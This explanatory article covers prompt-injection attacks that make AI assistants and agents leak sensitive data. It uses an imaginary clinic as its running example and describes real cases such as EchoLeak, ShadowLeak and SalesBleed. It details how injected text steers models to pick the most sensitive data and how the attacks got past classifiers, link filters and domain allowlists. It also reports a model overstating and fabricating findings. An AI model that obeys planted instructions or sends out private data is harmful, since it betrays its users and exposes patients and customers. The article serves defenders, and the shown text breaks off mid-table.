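# Prompt injection that makes AI models leak sensitive data: how the most valuable information is chosen and sent, and what limits it

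## What is prompt-injected exfiltration, and why does it work?

Prompt injection is text that an AI model treats as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider. In prompt-injected exfiltration, a language model reads a document for its user, obeys an instruction that a stranger planted there, and sends the stranger private information that the model holds or has just worked out. Researchers described the problem in 2023. It has grown more serious since, because many models now work as agents that use tools, for example to search files, open web pages or send email.

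A doctor at an imaginary clinic asks an AI assistant to summarise a patient's referral letter from another practice. The clinic's software also loads the patient's record, so the model's context (all the instructions, conversation, retrieved documents and tool results available to it when it writes) includes the patient's name, record number, medication and HIV diagnosis. A paragraph of the letter that doesn't show on the doctor's screen contains an instruction for the assistant to find the patient's name and most sensitive diagnosis and put both into a request to a web address outside the clinic.

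The assistant can open web pages, because doctors use it to look up drug guidelines. If it obeys the paragraph, it writes a tool call, which is a request for the surrounding software to run a function with arguments the model has written. The software then contacts the address. The doctor sees an ordinary summary, but the owner of the address receives an identifier (data that singles out a person) along with an assessment (a judgement about that person). The assessment doesn't have to come from the record. If the assistant has just compared the letter's blood results with older ones and concluded that the patient probably has an infection nobody has noted yet, it can send that conclusion the same way.

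| Party | In the clinic | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| User | The doctor | The request, and what happens to the summary |
| Operator | The clinic and its software supplier | The standing instructions, the records the software loads, the tools |
| Attacker | Whoever planted the paragraph | Some text in the letter, and the outside web address |
| Data subject | The patient | Nothing in the exchange |

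The attacker has no account at the clinic and never sees the record, but the assistant already has access to it, so the attacker needs only to redirect the assistant. A letter is one of several ways to deliver the injection. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* also lists compromised plug-ins, middleware and retrieval systems, all of which can work without the user noticing.

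### Direct injection, indirect injection and other leaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives a hospital example, in which a user overrides the developer's instructions and obtains a list of every patient with HIV. The clinic's case is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the model reads for an innocent user.

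*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. The paper argued that an application that fetches documents for a model blurs the line between data and instructions. It demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, then running on GPT-4, and on test applications the researchers built. It listed data theft among the threats, and suggested that a personal assistant could read an email containing instructions and follow them by looking up personal data and sending email. The models tested are now outdated, but this scenario is close to the clinic's.

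AI systems can also leak sensitive data without anyone planting an instruction, and those leaks need other remedies. A model may reproduce personal details that it memorised during training. Those details are stored in the model's weights, so a clinic does not face this leak if its records were never in any training set. The planted paragraph, however, can expose a record that the model first read that morning.

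Accidental oversharing involves no attacker. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* examined models that turn consultation transcripts into clinical notes. Every model included private information about third parties in its notes, and adding a privacy instruction reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. Faulty software can have a similar effect. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes shared assistants that expose one patient's details in another patient's session because the system cached old context.

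A user may also ask for data they should not see, such as a receptionist who requests psychiatric notes. Access control handles this if the assistant can retrieve only what that user may open. It does little against the planted paragraph, because the doctor may see the record and the assistant may read it on the doctor's behalf. Every access check passes, and the breach comes later, when the assistant follows the attacker's instructions.

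### Why the assistant can obey a letter

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. The clinic's standing instructions, the doctor's request, the record and the letter all arrive in one such sequence. Software inserts markers that label each part with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and developers train models to give some roles precedence over others. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version the Chain of Command. Every instruction has an authority level, and OpenAI instructs the model to prioritise accordingly. These rules describe how the model should behave, but nothing in the sequence itself stops it from acting on a sentence in the letter.

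SQL injection is a comparable weakness in older software that has largely been fixed. An attacker types a database command into a web page field, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fix this because the database engine never treats the field's contents as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such fix and may never get one, since inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". He prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem.

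The phrase comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler with permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data. Hardy argued that the compiler had both its own permissions and its customer's, with no way to keep them separate. He proposed using capabilities, which are single references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output using only the customer's permission.

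The clinic's assistant is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler, because it reads the record with the clinic's authority but acts on the wishes of someone who has none. The assistant is harder to repair, though. The compiler took a file name from its customer, and engineers could find the point in the code where the two authorities mixed. A language model takes in prose, any sentence of which may be a request, and has to infer on whose behalf to act. This is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", and why the advice is to limit what a fooled model can do instead of waiting for one that no text can fool.

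### Role confusion

A model can use more than the next token to work out who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern systems mark the start of each message with special tokens that ordinary text cannot produce. A model could identify the speaker by finding the last genuine marker and reading the label beside it, and a two-layer network is enough to do this. But training does not force a model to use this method, because guessing from other cues works almost as well in ordinary conversations.

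Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured what models use instead. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the label from a model's internal activations. Because the words were identical under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect. For a token *t* with internal state *h*ₜ, they define "Userness" as P(user | *h*ₜ), the probability the probe gives to the user role. They then relabelled the user text in 200 real conversations as tool output, the label that a web page or a fetched letter would carry, and measured its Userness in four open models. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, whereas it should have dropped to about zero if the models relied on the labels.

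The same researchers tested theft directly by having an agent summarise a web page that hid a command to send away a file. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 versions, some of which claimed that the user was speaking. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate, here the share in which the agent sent the file, rose from 2% where the command registered as least user-like to 70% where it registered as most user-like. The versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness.

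Imitating the model's own private reasoning was also effective. In a similar task, a plain planted command succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on all models. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist this forgery, apparently by treating reasoning that does not sound like their own as suspect, which would mean they still rely on style.

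It is not fully clear whether role confusion causes the model to obey or only accompanies obedience. Owain Mogford, whose job is to test AI systems by attacking them, repeated the work on one of the models, and the main results pointed the same way. Mogford then changed the model's internal state while leaving the text alone. Pushing along the probe's direction did little, but so did pushing along a direction built specifically to alter compliance, so the test could not settle the question. Transplanting the whole internal representation of a restyled, unsuccessful forgery cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size cut it just as much. A co-author of the paper replied that the causal claim never rested on the probe's direction, and that when the command is fixed and only its wrapping varies, it is hard to name a third factor that would raise both Userness and success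 without itself being a matter of role. That reply is persuasive for the file-theft experiment, but weaker for the forged reasoning that Mogford tested, because restyling it alters many things at once.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports more successful interventions, though on small open models from 2024. Its probes could distinguish commands that were instructions from commands that were only data, even when quotation marks and layout gave no clue (a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, changing the signal the probes read in layers 8 to 16 never altered which tool the model chose. The same change in layers 18 to 22 flipped 82% to 98% of choices. A probe can therefore read the distinction in layers where it does not yet affect the model's next action.

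The evidence for current models is behavioural. Edelman and colleagues planted text that imitated both a user's manner and the structure that separates messages. In a set of everyday tasks involving things such as calendars, email and bank accounts, the planted task succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on every model they tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). They also used AgentDojo, a public test suite of simulated tasks with planted attacks, to compare each planted request with the same request from the real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the requests when the user made them and 29.7% when they came from planted text, so on this test it was about as likely to follow a forged request as a real one.

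These figures are a poor guide to what would happen in the clinic, for two reasons. The researchers let the attacker insert any characters, including some that a careful tool would strip out, and the attacker's everyday tasks were no more harmful than the user's own. The results measure how often a model mistakes who is speaking, and a model that makes this mistake may still refuse to send a diagnosis. The results also cast some doubt on the idea that style alone determines who a model thinks is speaking. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content, Gemini 3.6 Flash was fooled almost only by false structure, and training an open model against one kind of cue barely protected it against the other.

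### The three conditions for theft

A fooled model can leak only data it has access to, and only if it has a way to send it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that theft becomes possible when one system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Developers now use this rule widely. Willison, a software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination.

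If the clinic's assistant summarises the letter without access to the patient's record, it may still obey the planted paragraph, but it can search only the letter, so the record stays safe. But it can send out the letter, which usually names the patient and the complaint. To leave the assistant with no sensitive data to leak, the clinic would also have to remove those details from the letter.

If instead the assistant reads nothing from outside, the paragraph never reaches the model. This is the hardest condition for a clinic to remove, because referrals, test reports and patients' emails all come from outside. Even a letter that staff filed last year is still outside text when the assistant opens the record today.

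The remaining option is to close every outbound route, meaning any path by which the model's output or actions can reach an outsider. The assistant might still find the name and the diagnosis, but it could put them only in a summary that the doctor alone reads. Willison found that vendors usually fixed published cases this way. The many affected products include Microsoft 365 Copilot (the EchoLeak case), Slack, ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM. Routes are easy to overlook, though, because even an image that loads from an outside address or a link that the user clicks can carry data out. A single connector can also meet all three conditions. One for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public posts that anyone could write, access private code, and publish. If a clinic cannot give up a route, it can keep the tool and use information flow control, in which ordinary software tracks labelled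 data and enforces where it may go.

Closing the exfiltration routes prevents theft, but the model remains just as easy to steer. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a supplier could write only the content attached to its own product and could not see the user's private information. Instructions planted in that content told a GPT-5 assistant to connect the product to whatever information it had about the user. The study used three simulated environments, with six models playing the user. The share of users who chose the product rose in all 18 combinations, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points depending on the environment, although the supplier received no private data. Instructions hidden in a letter to the clinic could likewise make the model use the patient's record to tilt its summary towards a particular drug or specialist.

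## How does the data travel from the model to the attacker?

Once the clinic's assistant has found the patient's name and diagnosis, another system, such as the doctor's browser, a server run by the assistant's supplier, or a mail system, has to send them to the attacker. Which system it is matters to the clinic because the one that makes the final request usually keeps the log of it, and the clinic can't access some of those logs.

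### Six outbound routes

| Route | Who makes the final request | Where a trace could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Content that loads automatically | The user's browser or app | The organisation's web traffic logs |
| A link the user clicks | The user's browser | The same logs, and the browser history |
| A page the agent opens | The agent's browsing tool, often on the provider's servers | The provider's record of tool calls |
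| A message the agent sends | A mail or chat server, acting for the user's account | Sent messages and mail server logs |
| Arguments passed to a malicious tool | The tool's own code | The agent's record of tool calls, and network logs if the tool runs locally |
| Text the agent writes where outsiders can read it | The attacker, by opening the page | The site's record of edits and visits |

An answer in a chat window can include an image from another site, which the browser fetches as soon as the answer appears. If the planted paragraph has made the model write the diagnosis into the image's address, the browser's request sends the diagnosis to the attacker's site. The doctor sees a broken image at most. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, traces the technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Bing's chatbot. The clinic's web logs would record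 the request, but because browsers normally encrypt their traffic, many logs would keep only the site's name and not the full address containing the data.

A link in the answer works the same way, except that no data leaves until the doctor clicks it. The doctor might notice a strange address first, but this is unlikely because the link's visible text can be anything and few people check the address behind it.

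An agent with a browsing tool, like the clinic's assistant, can send data without displaying anything or needing the user to click. Where the tool runs determines who can see the request. A coding agent on an employee's laptop sends it through the employer's network, while a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT sends it from its provider's data centre, so it doesn't pass through the employer's network.

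Some agents can also send messages. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a case in which researchers built an agent on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and got it to email out dozens of records, as many as would fit in one message, without any human action. Microsoft issued a fix within two months. The researchers concluded from their own tests that the fix was mainly a filter on incoming prompts. If so, the agent can still send email, and the fix depends on the filter recognising the next injection. Sending data by message tends to leave the victim with good evidence, because the sent message is a copy of what was lost, unless the agent can also delete it.

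A malicious tool can receive the data less obviously, through the arguments an agent passes to it. An agent picks its tools by name and description, and a tool can't see the conversation unless the agent copies it into those arguments. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write names and descriptions that would make an agent copy it. During training, a description scored zero if the agent ignored the tool, one point if the agent chose it, and up to one more point for how closely the arguments reproduced the agent's context. The descriptions presented the context as something the tool needed to work properly, and contained no overt command.

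The researchers trained the attack on 800 simulated users and tested it on 200 others, with the agent running on the same open model as in training. The agent chose the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's request and for 89% when it was the conversation history. The copied text scored 0.99 and 0.85, respectively, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was not used in training, it still chose the tool 71% and 67% of the time. A separate test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the malicious tool from a set of 20 in 22 of 100 cases. Four detectors that read tool descriptions missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones.

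In all of these tests the user had already installed the tool, so the figures leave out installation, the step at which a careful organisation would stop the attack. Stopping it there is getting harder. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets in open repositories. Once such a tool is installed, a call to it looks like any other tool call in the agent's log. If the tool runs on the attacker's server, the call itself delivers the data, so there is no later request to catch.

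Lastly, an agent may be able to write somewhere that outsiders can read, as with the GitHub connector that could open private code and publish. In the clinic, this might be a booking page that other practices can open. The assistant's edit appears under the name of the doctor whose account it uses. The attacker collects the data by visiting the page, and the visit looks like anyone else's. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists an agent's publication of a software package among the incidents on record by August 2026, so agents do sometimes publish where their owners didn't intend.

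### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of the automatic-loading route is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chat history. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email people who do. The security company Aim Security found that one email was enough to make Copilot send out data from its context. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack got past each safeguard.

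The employee didn't have to open the email, but Copilot had to retrieve it while answering an unrelated question. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary office topics and repeated the instructions in each.

Microsoft screened incoming material with a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions. The email passed because it read as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. Ravia adds that good training data for such classifiers is scarce, since an injection can be about almost any topic and written in almost any tone or language.

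The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive item it could find into a web address. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user saw them, but the filter missed links written in a less common, valid format. At this stage, the employee had to click the link for the attack to work. The researchers then replaced the link with an image. The filter missed the image for the same reason, and the browser would load it without a click.

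The browser blocked the image because the attacker's site wasn't on Microsoft's list of permitted image domains for the page. But the list included Microsoft's own services, and the researchers found two that would fetch an outside address on request. The one in SharePoint worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker, while the one in Teams had no such condition. The browser could therefore send the data to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's site.

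Copilot also normally cites the documents it used for an answer, and that citation might have led the employee to the strange email. The email included an instruction to leave the citation out.

These safeguards checked the wording of an email, the way a link was written, and the name of a domain. None of them detected that confidential text was being sent to an outsider. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, which is now long out of date, but a better model would not have fixed the link filter or the domain list, because both were ordinary software.

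According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Security built the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began partial repairs in the spring and completed them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, while Reddy and Gujral say only that there was no evidence of its use outside research.

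A customer would have had trouble checking, because its own logs would have shown an employee's browser connecting to Teams, which is routine traffic. Reddy and Gujral note that the request reaching the attacker could come from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's own internet address.

### ShadowLeak

Three months later, a flaw in ChatGPT let data leave without even that log entry. The flaw was in Deep Research, a mode that reads sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to a Gmail account and let it browse the web. The security company Radware sent a test mailbox an email with hidden instructions, then asked Deep Research to go through the day's messages. The agent took an employee's name and address from a different email and opened a URL that contained them.

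According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the agent at first refused plain instructions to send personal data out and treated the attacker's address as suspicious. The researchers could read parts of the agent's reasoning, and they revised the email after each failure until a version succeeded in every repeated test. This is an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker adjusts it after seeing how the defence responds.

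The employee's browser made the request in EchoLeak, whereas OpenAI's servers made it in ShadowLeak and nothing passed through the victim's device or network. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a shorter advisory on the same flaw, points out that an organisation's own list of permitted addresses cannot block this traffic, because the traffic never reaches the equipment that enforces the list. OpenAI restricted the sites from which the chat window would load images, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open, so the attacker could use any destination.

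The organisation could still have found the malicious email in its mailbox if it had known to look, but it would have depended on OpenAI's records to prove that data had leaked.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. Radware used Gmail as its example, but Deep Research could also read from Google Drive, Outlook, Teams, GitHub and other services, and an outsider can place text in most of them.

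### Disclosures from 2026

A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot had a second, similar flaw. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three bugs that could let an attacker take emails, meeting details, files and one-time login codes from Copilot's enterprise search. The victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site and contained the injected instruction. The data then left without another click, partly through a bug that let the attacker make a server send the outgoing request.

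Microsoft assigned the flaw a catalogue number on 4 June, The Next Web reports, and has since fixed it. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), the company called the flaw critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak, which put much the same data at risk, scored 9.3. The difference is probably partly because CVSS gives lower scores to flaws that need the victim to act.

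Salesforce has had to repair Agentforce, its platform for AI agents that work with customer records, several times. In July 2025 Noma Security reported a flaw it called ForcedLeak. The head of Aim Security's research team described it to The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak. According to Varonis, the list of permitted domains failed here too, this time because one domain on it had expired, and data sent there would have set off no alert. By 8 September Salesforce had stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*.

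In April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, disclosed that attackers could use public forms to extract data from Agentforce and from Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, which Zenity published that September. Many companies have a web form where prospective customers leave their details, and Salesforce copies each entry into the customer database. An attacker could fill in the form with an injection and wait for an agent to process the entry. In Zenity's test, the injection made the agent collect company names and deal sizes.

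The data then left through the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find a website. Whoever runs a domain can see lookups for it, so a lookup can carry information even if no page loads. Salesforce's control on untrusted addresses, the same kind that had closed ForcedLeak, didn't stop the data from leaving. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

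Atlassian's response to a similar report was much slower. Its agent Rovo works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a file with a hidden injection and asks Rovo to organise some tasks. Rovo reads the tasks and documents, then opens an address on the attacker's site with their contents attached, without asking for approval. The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because the setting removed the search but not the tool that opens the results. A user who returned to the conversation later would see the suggested task updates but no sign of the theft.

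PromptArmor reported this on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number but then did not respond to more than two months of reminders, and the flaw had not been fixed when PromptArmor published. Rovo also loaded images from outside addresses, the same method of sending out data that Rehberger had demonstrated on Bing three years earlier.

### Have criminals used it?

All of these cases come from researchers who attacked systems to report them, but accounts of their work can make it sound as if the attacks happened outside research. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product, though they report no sign that anyone outside research used it. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) classifies Capsule's findings as harm that has already occurred because the flaws "were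 exploited in practice", which seems to mean the researchers' own tests. Matsuoka's rule is stricter and more useful here. A successful attack in a controlled setting shows that a mechanism works, but only a confirmed compromise outside the laboratory counts as an incident.

Injections exist on live websites. In April 2026 Google published findings from a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for typical injection phrases, used the Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and checked the results by hand. Most matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections were largely pranks, attempts to win better placement in AI answers, and notices telling AI systems to leave the site.

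A small number of the prompt injections were meant to steal data, and these were crude. The example Google published was a site owner's experiment. Google's researchers found no significant use of the exfiltration prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it includes commands to delete files as well as attempts to steal data.

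Google's method would miss the most capable attacks. Google searched for known phrases, but EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier because it contained none. Google also searched only public pages, while EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by email and SalesBleed through a form.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, concludes more alarmingly from similar material that attackers are "actively" weaponising injection. Its examples include hidden text meant to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer, and several attempts to make agents pay money. One case concerned the leak of sensitive information, using plainly visible text at the foot of a personal website. Unit 42 rated that case critical because its severity scale is based on the attacker's intent. It had little information about which injections succeed and knew of no confirmed success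 against a working ad reviewer, so the report is good evidence of attempted attacks but weak evidence of losses.

When attackers on the open web show a clear motive, it is usually payment. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency. There are also hints that attackers are organised. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security) reports that researchers at Forcepoint, another security company, found the same injection templates on several domains and inferred that someone was supplying tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

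By the summer, criminals could buy such tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which IT Brief New Zealand covered at the end of July, describes subscriptions sold on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month. The products generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain prompt injections. Several samples are designed to steal data. One is a calendar invitation that appears in the victim's calendar without being accepted. It instructs the AI model to upload files to a location the attacker controls and then erase the instructions.

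Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would read the text in one of the PDFs, because of where the seller put it. An advertisement also doesn't show that the product works or that anyone has bought it.

Confirmed thefts are rare. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* put the number of confirmed prompt injection victims at a handful. Two months later, Proofpoint wrote that the vast majority of reporting still came from research and speculation. Both companies sell protection against these attacks and have no reason to play them down, so their low estimates are more believable.

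Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' use of generative models in their own operations as reaching "industrial-scale". Proofpoint guesses that criminals haven't started attacking other people's agents because deceiving people still works well enough. That explanation is plausible, but it would stop being true as agents gain access to more valuable data.

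But some thefts may have gone unnoticed. A company whose data was stolen through a flaw like ShadowLeak would have had no record of the request, and one attacked through Rovo would have found a normal conversation. The low count of victims is therefore better evidence about routes that leave traces, such as email, than about pages that a hosted agent opens by itself.

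## How is the model made to choose what is worth sending?

An attacker who has found a way to get data out still has to tell the model what to send, usually without having seen any of it. The injected instruction can name particular fields, describe a category of information, or ask the model to pick whatever is most sensitive.

| The instruction asks for | Example in the clinic | What the attacker must know in advance |
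|---|---|---|
| Named fields | The patient's name and HIV status | Which fields the record contains, and which of them are worth having |
| A described category | Anything about mental or sexual health | What this kind of organisation usually holds |
| The model's own choice | The most damaging fact about the patient | Nothing about the data |

An instruction can also specify some of the data and leave the model to choose the rest. The paragraph in the clinic's letter specified the patient's name but left the assistant to decide which diagnosis was the most sensitive.

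In their tests, researchers often tell the model which fields to send, partly because this makes the result easy to score. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) targeted the user's name, date of birth and address in all 45 of its web-browsing tasks. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) used AgentDojo's simulated bank and asked for items such as a password, a home address and an account balance. Nearly every bank customer has these, so the attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim. But an attacker who names fields gets only those fields. If the attacker asks for a patient's HIV status and the result is negative, the attacker doesn't learn about the psychiatric admission recorded two pages later.

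An instruction that describes a category can find more information than an instruction that names a single item. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports a flaw in the personal version of Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft patched in August 2026. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot ran the instruction in it. One of the researchers' instructions named a single field, the address of whoever had sent the latest email. Others described categories, such as emails containing passwords, or files whose names suggested credentials or personnel matters. To target passwords, the attacker only had to guess that people email them to each other, and in one test Copilot returned an email containing one.

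An attacker's instructions can name a category of data so broad that the model does most of the choosing. The ShadowLeak email, as Matsuoka summarises it, instructed the agent to find "sensitive inbox data".

EchoLeak left the whole choice to the model. According to Ravia, the email told Copilot to take the most sensitive secret or personal information from the document, the context or earlier messages. The researchers did this because their email would sit in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question, and they couldn't know what the question would be or which files Copilot would fetch to answer it. A request for the most sensitive item works in either case, while a request for a salary would have found nothing if the employee had asked about a merger.

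The model can choose only from the information in its context. For Copilot, this meant the chat history, the material it had fetched to answer the question, and a few details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. If the user had asked about parking, even the most sensitive item might have been worthless to an attacker. An agent that can run its own searches has more to choose from, because the injected instruction can tell it to search for sensitive data before it picks what to send.

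### LLM scope violation

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, coined the term "LLM scope violation" for what EchoLeak's email did. Ravia defines it as a case where an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. The email came from outside the company, so it should have had no control over internal data. The violation breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Ravia compares the email to a program with few permissions that reaches protected files through one with more, similar to what happened with Hardy's compiler.

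Ravia wanted a narrow term because one had helped before. "Buffer overflow" covers many bugs in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. One kind, the stack overflow, has its own defence, the stack canary, which works because it tests for one specific event. The canary is a known value stored in memory near the data. If the value has changed when the program checks it, something has overflowed, and the program stops.

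In EchoLeak, the attacker doesn't have the data, so the attacker's text has to refer to material outside itself, however innocent the wording. Ravia calls this the "core red flag" of the attack. A defender can therefore check whether an outside document contains instructions about anything beyond its own contents, which is a more specific test than whether the document looks malicious.

Legitimate letters often refer to private data that they don't contain. A specialist may ask the clinic to check a new prescription against the patient's current medication, or a hospital may ask it to send the latest blood results. A detector that flagged every such reference would flag much of the clinic's post. If the doctor tells the assistant to deal with one of these letters, it's hard to say whether the doctor has explicitly consented to everything requested in it.

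The letter's wording also helps somewhat to distinguish an honest request from an attack. A specialist knows what information the case requires and asks for it by name, so an honest letter will rarely ask for the most sensitive thing in the record. But an attacker who knows that defenders look for this can ask for the blood results instead. The answer's destination is a more reliable sign, and the software can check it without interpreting the letter.

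Willison doubted that the term was needed. He wrote on the day of the disclosure that the pattern wasn't new, and that the underlying fault was still that the model can't take into account where its tokens came from. That is a fair account of the cause, but the software around the model can identify which text came from an outside email, so its developers can use the idea even if the model can't. Aim Labs says it has built a guardrail on this principle, though Ravia gives no figures for how many attacks it catches or how many legitimate emails it blocks.

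### The model's own conclusions

The most valuable item may be a conclusion that isn't stored anywhere until the assistant writes it, like the unnoted infection that the clinic's assistant worked out from the blood results. A thief who took the letters and test results would have needed a doctor to reach the same conclusion, but the planted paragraph makes the assistant read them and send only the conclusion. A lender's risk rating or a lawyer's estimate of a client's chances condenses a file in the same way.

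Such a conclusion is also harder to protect. The clinic may have marked the HIV diagnosis in the record as confidential, but a sentence the assistant has just written has no marking unless the software adds one. A tool that looks for copies of stored documents in outgoing traffic has nothing to compare it with.

Saved conversations may still contain conclusions the assistant reached earlier. Varonis says an injected instruction could request, among other things, the last ten chat messages and everything in Copilot's saved memory. If a doctor has used an assistant all week, its chat history may be a better target than the patient records, because the assistant has already picked out what matters in each record.

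In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to extract large amounts of private data and categorise it by intelligence value. The attackers were operating Claude themselves, not injecting prompts into a victim's assistant, but the campaign shows that data thieves will use a model to sort what they steal.

Attackers can't fully rely on the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. The spies in that campaign could check its claims against the files. Someone who receives only a single line from a clinic's records has nothing to check it against, but a false diagnosis next to a real name can still harm the patient.

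### Why a name and a diagnosis belong together

A name on its own tells the attacker that someone is a patient at the clinic, which is often of little use. An HIV diagnosis on its own tells the attacker that one of the clinic's patients has HIV, which anyone could have guessed. Together they are a fact about a particular person, and the attacker can use it for blackmail or sell it to someone who will. (Removing the name doesn't always break the connection, because other details can identify a person too.)

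In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025), 677 people and 13 models rated texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private) and gave their reasons. One participant wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Others went by the topic and thought mental health more private than a product review. Nearly all of the models' explanations were similarly about how sensitive the content was and how easily a reader could identify someone from it. A model that reasons like this, when told to find the most sensitive item, will probably choose a fact with a name attached even if the instruction doesn't mention names. But the rating scale mentioned identifiers, so the models may partly have been repeating their instructions.

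*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) also reports a numerical result, but it supports less than it first appears to. The study masked different parts of 555 documents from the European Court of Human Rights, and a small model then scored each version on the same five-point scale.

| Version of the documents | Average score | Reduction |
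|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.25 | |
| Direct identifiers masked (such as names and passport numbers) | 2.91 | 0.34 |
| Indirect identifiers masked (such as age, nationality and profession) | 3.02 | 0.23 |
| Both masked | 1.39 | 1.86 |

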